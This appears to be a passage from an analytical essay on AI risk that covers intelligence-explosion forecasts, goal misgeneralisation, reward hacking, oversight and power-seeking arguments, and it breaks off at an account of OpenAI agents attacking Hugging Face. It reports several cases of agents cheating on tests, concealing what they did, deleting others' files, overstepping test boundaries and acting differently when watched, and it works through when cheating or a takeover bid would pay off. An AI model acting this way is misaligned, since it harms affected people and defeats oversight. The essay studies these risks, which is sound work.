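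The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that research gets harder because people find the easiest ideas first. His examples include computer chips, where doubling the number of components now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that increase came over roughly twenty doublings, so each one needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the speed of research, that speedup would far outweigh the added difficulty, and progress would accelerate.

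Thorstad doubts that it would. He argues that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in what computers can do, for example at chess. These diminishing returns matter more than the 18-fold figure. If the speed of research doubled once every five doublings of chip density, the work needed would double just as often, and progress would stay steady. If it took more than five, progress would slow. AI companies can also improve their algorithms, so the chip example doesn't settle what will happen, but people who expect an intelligence explosion need to show that research would speed up faster than the work needed grows.

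Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. In AI research, an obvious candidate is training models to test ideas, which is limited by the available computing power. If the first round of improvement took twelve months, and six of those were spent waiting for experiments that nobody could shorten, every later round would take at least six months, however fast the AI systems thought.

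### Whether the loop has started

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal information. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

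Another possible explanation is that Anthropic benefited from training models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI had a year earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looked at an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it began this kind of training, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to AI doing the research, because agents weren't good enough then.

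In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can invent new methods. It asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

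This result doesn't contradict METR's estimate. AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments, even if people still have most of the good ideas. But even if AI did everything else instantly, progress would still be limited by how fast people came up with ideas. For the loop to run without people, AI has to get better at what Epoch AI tested.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought breaks the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) found METR's estimate strong evidence for the first stage, but it changed his view only slightly on the second, where a shortage of computing power could hold research back. Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in its computing power, which counts against the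 view that extra labour barely helps. But computing power might still limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson thought an intelligence explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way".

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that even if AI methods improved very quickly, the effects would depend on how fast people put them to use.

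Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from areas where errors can do serious harm. In an earlier study, they listed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as predicting which offenders are likely to commit another crime. Most of the software relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for detecting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators and cautious organisations slow adoption for good reasons, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to continue.

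They also think that AI will often have to learn from real-world experience, which is slow to gather. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could let them make thousands of mistakes on real roads. Developing drugs or economic policies may require experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow to expand quickly.

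Their objection to superintelligence is that intelligence is hard to define, let alone to measure on a single scale, and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People became powerful mainly through technology, and could use AI to become more so. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that computers far surpass humans at chess, but expect this to be rare outside simple games. Where chance decides much of the outcome, the best people may already be close to the limit of what is possible. (No amount of intelligence helps anyone predict a fair coin.)

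The AI Futures Project published the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The most important adopters in the scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it.

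This is a good answer about self-improvement, because hospitals' slow adoption of AI doesn't slow research at OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan would respond that the danger comes from using AI in the world rather than from developing it. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 is evidence against that, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in a test environment and no customer had adopted them.

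The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took longer because present AI needs far more data than people do, but this could change. This argument applies less well to medicine, where testing a drug that takes a year to work requires a trial of at least a year, however clever the people or machines running it. But AI research needs few experiments of that kind.

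The objection that intelligence has no single measure resembles a joke paper's "proof" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a person. Similarly, it may make no sense to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. "Far more intelligent than humans" can therefore mean something, though this doesn't show that AI will get there, or that such a system would be powerful enough to defeat people who had AI tools of their own.

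The two sides also agree that there probably won't be a sudden moment when AI self-improvement begins. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take a gradually larger part in AI research. The AI Futures Project also expects gradual change, but uses the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it," to argue that such change can still be dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated parts of their view in May 2026. With three colleagues, they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They nevertheless counted the experiment as more evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They still expected AI to affect employment slowly, and growth and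 unemployment figures at the time showed no upheaval. But they emphasised that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system that set out to cause harm wouldn't have to wait either, so slow adoption is a much better reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment than forecasts of catastrophe.

### When it might happen

Forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

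| Forecaster | When they made the forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program | Median of mid-2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
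| Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
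| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

The April forecast comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the August and November forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Patel's forecast appears in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The last two come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

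The institute's milestone is very demanding, since a single occupation in which good professionals still beat AI would delay it. Its medians are also conditional on the milestone coming this century, so they exclude the possibility that it comes later or never. On the other hand, the panel answered before METR's November reports.

Those reports changed the AI Futures Project's forecast considerably. In August, even its most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment of Anthropic the biggest reason for their new dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from a new kind of training, as nostalgebraist suspects, much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Their earlier scenario also predicted faster progress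 than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

Most other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the institute's medians earlier, though perhaps not by decades. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who were wrong about next year's test scores may still be right that the last few occupations will take a long time to automate.

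Even people who work on the measurements find forecasting hard. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 66 hours), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported up to 27 hours, on harder tasks, which is close to the original guess. It is also unclear how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that perhaps no finite length would be enough.

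Of these dates, only Patel's is for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Someone who expects AI to match professionals in 2050 might expect superintelligence a year later or a century later, depending on how hard they think research will be by then. People would have more than twenty years to make such systems safe if the institute's medians are right, but perhaps only a year or two if Lifland and colleagues are right.

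## Would such systems want what people want?

The time available to make such systems safe would matter less if intelligence reliably brought good aims with it. Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, that it does not. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, which is something a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.)

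Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at working out which actions lead to which results, and that skill is useful for any goal. If a programmer reverses one sign in a strong chess program's scoring, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

Some philosophers reply that a clever enough being would discover moral truths and act on them. It might well discover them, if they exist, but plenty of people know that something is wrong and do it anyway. The reply therefore works only if understanding a moral truth always moves a being to act on it. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries, so it would be unwise to rely on it here.

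The thesis shows only that bad goals are possible, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is equally possible. Any case that bad goals are likely has to come from how training works, because training strongly favours some outcomes over others. Some people argue instead that a superintelligence will probably have a goal that leaves no room for humans, because most conceivable goals leave none. But nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks never work. Far more networks fit their training examples and then fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually succeed on both.

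### How training shapes aims

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour because they can't see its aims. If two aims produce the same behaviour in every training task, they get the same scores, so the scoring doesn't favour either one.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a simple video game, CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so an agent that aimed for the coin and one that aimed for the right end would have made the same moves and earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped the obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

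The scoring in that experiment was correct, since the agent never earned a reward without reaching a coin. But in every training level, the two aims led to the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

This remedy works if developers can think of the rival aims in advance and stage situations in which those aims lead to different actions. An agent that runs a company's computer systems would act the same way nearly all the time whether it aimed to help the company or to look helpful to whoever is checking. Some situations are also very hard to stage. A system that obeys people and one that obeys them only while they can switch it off would act differently only once people had lost that ability. Developers can fake that situation, but a capable system might recognise the fake.

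Faulty scoring causes a different problem, reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and in 20 of them the automatic tests wrongly reject correct programs and accept only a trick. A model that always writes correct programs scores 980, while one that does whatever passes the tests scores 1,000. Training then favours the wrong aim, and the advantage grows with every mistake in the tests.

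A habit of cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Whether models have goals at all

In this debate, a system has a goal if it steers towards some result from many starting points and tries another route when one is blocked. It need not be conscious or feel anything. By this standard, a chess program has the goal of winning, and a coding agent that tries a fourth fix after three have failed has the goal of getting the program to run, at least until the task ends.

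A common objection is that language models have no lasting goals. They learned to continue text written by millions of people, so the same model can play a pacifist in one conversation and a warlord in the next. Small changes in wording can also reverse what a model does. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a top program, as a test of "your ability". Another chess program was available on the computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never disclosed this.

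Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it didn't use the chess program in any of five runs. That supports Hoang's view that some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous instructions, but five runs is very few. A model that cheated 40% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing five runs without cheating. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why Astra kept quiet about the chess program all 20 times.

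Seeing other agents cheat can also make an AI agent more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated without having seen another agent do so, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

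These results count against the idea that current models secretly pursue one fixed plan in every conversation. But they are not very reassuring, because if a model's aims depend on its surroundings, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Companies also want agents that stick to a task for days despite obstacles and distractions, so they have a commercial reason to train for more persistent goals.

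### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

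| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

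The exact ranking is uncertain because Faisal's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. (An agent that cheated only in one of five runs of one scenario would average 0.8%.) Capable agents clearly don't have to cheat often, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

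Even an agent that cheated in only 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. According to The Decoder, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because they may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect.

The figures are evidence for the less dramatic part of the premise, that training often produces aims its designers did not intend. They provide little evidence about whether the unintended aims of a much more capable system would clash with human survival. Deleting a colleague's file is far from wanting people dead, and a system could cheat on its work and otherwise leave people alone.

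### What developers' own checks have found

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authority, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

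These two faults are worse together, because a model that oversteps and then hides it gives people no chance to correct it. The decision shows that a company can detect such faults and will sometimes cancel a launch because of them. It also shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than the one before, so alignment doesn't automatically improve with ability. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company under more financial pressure might have applied a lower standard.

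Developers also try to prevent misalignment earlier, by screening training data for harmful material. This is difficult because narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and in unrelated conversations it sometimes produced arguments that AI should enslave humans. Because the examples consisted of requests for code followed by flawed answers, screening only for hostile statements about people would probably have missed them. Screening for security flaws could have caught them, but developers would first have had to suspect that training on flawed code can change what a model writes about people.

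The most thorough public argument that current models are safe enough is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all situations, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from lesser kinds of misalignment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

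METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

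The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review's reasoning matters more than its verdict. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, that reason will stop holding as they improve, and METR's measurements suggest they are improving very quickly. A reason based on the models' goals would hold for longer, but METR did not find enough evidence to give one.

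### The case for optimism

Optimists argue that models learn what people mean by harm, consent or a job done properly before anyone trains them to act. Text written by people is full of promises, apologies, court cases and arguments about fairness, so a model has to learn these concepts to predict it well. Later training then only has to connect the model's behaviour to concepts it already has. This also answers most of the older worry that AI would misunderstand what people wish for.

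It is a good argument, because training tends to build on what a model already represents well. But models have learned about con artists and people who cut corners from the same text, and pleasing a grader is also a familiar human idea. Trying to please the grader even fits the scores better than trying to do what people want, because the two differ only when graders make mistakes, and pleasing the grader then scores higher.

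Tests in Britain suggest that an AI model can understand a rule and still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tests with explicit limits, did not prompt any of them to cheat, and used an automated monitor to look for violations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol identified certain actions as prohibited in its reasoning, then took them. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

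Optimists can reply that these are early products and that developers are now fixing the fault. The decline in cheating supports them. Seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The reason the newest models behave better is less clear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests.

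The same uncertainty arose after a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise, with real internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of them, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it came from awareness, the tests are a poor guide to how the models behave in real use.

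Optimists also point out that people find failures and correct them. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four such incidents and nothing else as severe. That is a serious effort, and four is a small number for a system used on this scale.

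The search had limits, though. A first scan, of about 141,000 records, had missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The larger search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misconduct that left no such signs. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million records that this step flagged, because no team of people could read that many.

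### When people cannot check the work

Correction depends on somebody noticing the failure. Suppose that in training, honest work that succeeds earns one point, a cheat that nobody notices also earns one point, and anything else earns nothing. If checkers catch a share *c* of cheats, and the model succeeds honestly with probability *s*, cheating earns more on average whenever

1 − *c* > *s*.

If checkers catch 90% of cheats, cheating is rewarded more often than honest work only on tasks that the model would honestly complete less than 10% of the time. If they catch 30%, cheating is rewarded more often on every task with an honest success rate below 70%. So the pressure to cheat is greatest on work that is hard for the model to do and hard for people to judge, and that includes much of what people would want a superintelligence to do.

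Developers can punish cheating as well as withhold the reward. If a model loses a point whenever checkers catch it, cheating scores higher on average than honest work only when 1 − 2*c* > *s*, which is never true once checkers catch at least half of the cheating. But if they catch only 5%, cheating still scores higher on any task with an honest success rate below 90%. The cheating that checkers miss also goes unpunished, so training may teach models concealment along with honesty.

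The optimists' case therefore extends to superintelligence better in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, however clever its author, so *c* can stay close to 100%. Software is harder to check because tests cover only what their authors thought of. For advice on military strategy or economic policy, people may wait years to see the result and then disagree about what caused it.

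AI systems could help with the checking, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A reviewer that explains a flaw to a person can raise *c* even when the person would never have found the flaw alone. This is probably the best hope for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, but it needs reviewers whose own aims are sound, or that at least don't miss the same flaws as the systems they review. Companies can't assume either condition holds if they train the reviewers in the same way as those systems.

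Alignment research is one of the fields where results are hard to check. Many optimists expect capable AI systems to work out how to align their successors. If such a system proposed a training method that only seemed to work, researchers would have to spot the flaw before using the method on a system more capable than they are.

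## Would they seek power?

An AI system with unintended aims isn't necessarily dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument for extinction risk therefore also needs a reason why such systems would try to take control from people. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival.

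Few people deny the weak form of the thesis, that power is useful for many goals. The argument for extinction depends on the strong form, that capable AI systems will try to disempower humans. Most of the reasoning that people offer for the strong form supports only the weak one.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers counteracted these drives. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer if somebody switched it off or reprogrammed it to destroy them.

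Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard definition in 2012, in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. He argued that some means would help agents with many different goals succeed in many different situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He wrote little about power as such. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that later researchers made power central because survival, resources and information all let an agent do more.

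Most of the later dispute is about Bostrom's inference. Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used "power" to mean roughly the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, as Turner described it in his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

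A toy case shows how the theorem works. Suppose an AI system can either let people switch it off or stay on and bring about any one of three outcomes. Suppose also that its goal is chosen at random, so that shutdown and the three other outcomes are equally likely to be what it values most. A system that always does what is best for its goal will accept shutdown only if it values shutdown most, so it will stay on under three quarters of random goals. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99%.

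The system in this example stays on because most of the things it might want are possible only if it does. It has no fear of death or desire for power.

The theorem doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. For example, a goal might value shutdown at 10, A at 5, B at 3 and C at 1. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes. Six give shutdown the 10, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any starting goal, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer, as long as the larger set of outcomes includes a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

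The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best plan for its goal, but real systems come out of training with habits and make mistakes. It also counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, whereas training makes some goals far more likely than others. The proof is not directly about people, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents which care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

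### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together, each stronger than the last:

1. Certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people don't want to rule the world either, and not only because they expect to fail. Anyone who defends the third claim has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

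The most common informal argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems would seek power to this degree. Thorstad accepts that developers will probably deploy systems that are misaligned to some extent, but the green-tea system is misaligned too. The argument works only if the systems hardly mind disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh everything they do mind. He thinks the known failures fall far short of this, and many come from very simple programs. One such program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

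Language models have a much better grasp of what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. But the question was hypothetical, so the model gave up nothing by refusing, and the British tests described earlier showed that a model can recognise a prohibition and still break it.

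Thorstad has three objections to the theorem. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, and a system might avoid shutdown so that it can keep helping people or saving whales. To support the third claim, someone would have to show that avoiding shutdown requires disempowering humanity.

He also objects that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose developers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a place the system can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If there are four ways of counting sheep, the toy case has seven outcomes, and four sevenths of random goals now favour Dreamland. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could make AI systems harmless by adding enough ways of counting sheep. A clever system might instead see that these are all much the same, but then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what it would do.

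The last objection is about where goals come from. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if someone swapped the values he puts on those two outcomes, but that doesn't mean he nearly turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the share of possible rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments, in the previous section, was similar. Thorstad's objection defeats the theorem as a forecast of what trained systems will do, but it doesn't show that training will give them his values.

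### What random goals would lead to

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers Bostrom more support. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably do.

Gallow argues that there is a gap in Bostrom's inference. Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the time it takes to get. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if a superintelligence only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

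Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The toy case gives three quarters rather than half because the system gets another choice if it stays on. When Gallow allows for later choices, he also finds a bias towards actions that keep more of them open. He finds two other biases, towards actions that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires.

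The last of these is easy to see in an example. Suppose a system can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them puts two outcomes within reach and changing them only one. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one it now values most, it will keep its desires two thirds of the time. (Some philosophers reject even this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals.)

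None of the three biases leads reliably to harming people. A world without humans might offer a superintelligence fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. A bias toward more choices could even lead a system to risk its own survival. It would lead the system to play Russian roulette if surviving each round brought another choice and the safe option brought none.

A bias can also be real but make little difference. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also concludes that finding out more will take careful empirical work on what AI systems want.

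### The best replies

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely in a wider range of ways. He proves that if one situation offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the better situation. If the extra options expand the agent's possibilities in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

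But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about the few it likes.

Near-absolute power is different, because it would let an agent get almost anything it might want. How tempting it is depends heavily on the chance of success. Suppose a system can leave things as they are, which is worth *u* to it on a scale from 0 to 1, or make a bid for complete control. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the bid succeeds with probability *p*, the system does better on average by making it whenever

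*p* > *u*.

If *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, only 1% of systems with a 1% chance of success would attempt a takeover, compared with 95% of systems with a 95% chance. The same goals could therefore lead a weak system to behave well and a strong one to attempt a takeover, which would make the good behaviour of today's models less reassuring.

This calculation leaves out any dislike of taking control from people, which Thorstad expects training to instil. It also assumes that success is likely enough to make the attempt attractive. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. He also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power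 would be more than enough to worry about, so defenders of the argument don't need to prove that it certainly would.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming that goals are random. It argues that people's ability to override a system is a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, provided the system keeps pursuing that goal over time. Gallow's doubts about random desires don't affect this argument. But the argument doesn't establish how large the disadvantage is, and it might be tiny for a system whose goal people are happy to let it pursue.

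The strong form therefore depends on what systems learned to care about in training and how much harm they will accept to reach a goal. The behavior of some OpenAI agents in July 2026 provided evidence about both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which had weaker safeguards than its public products and were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have been impossible.

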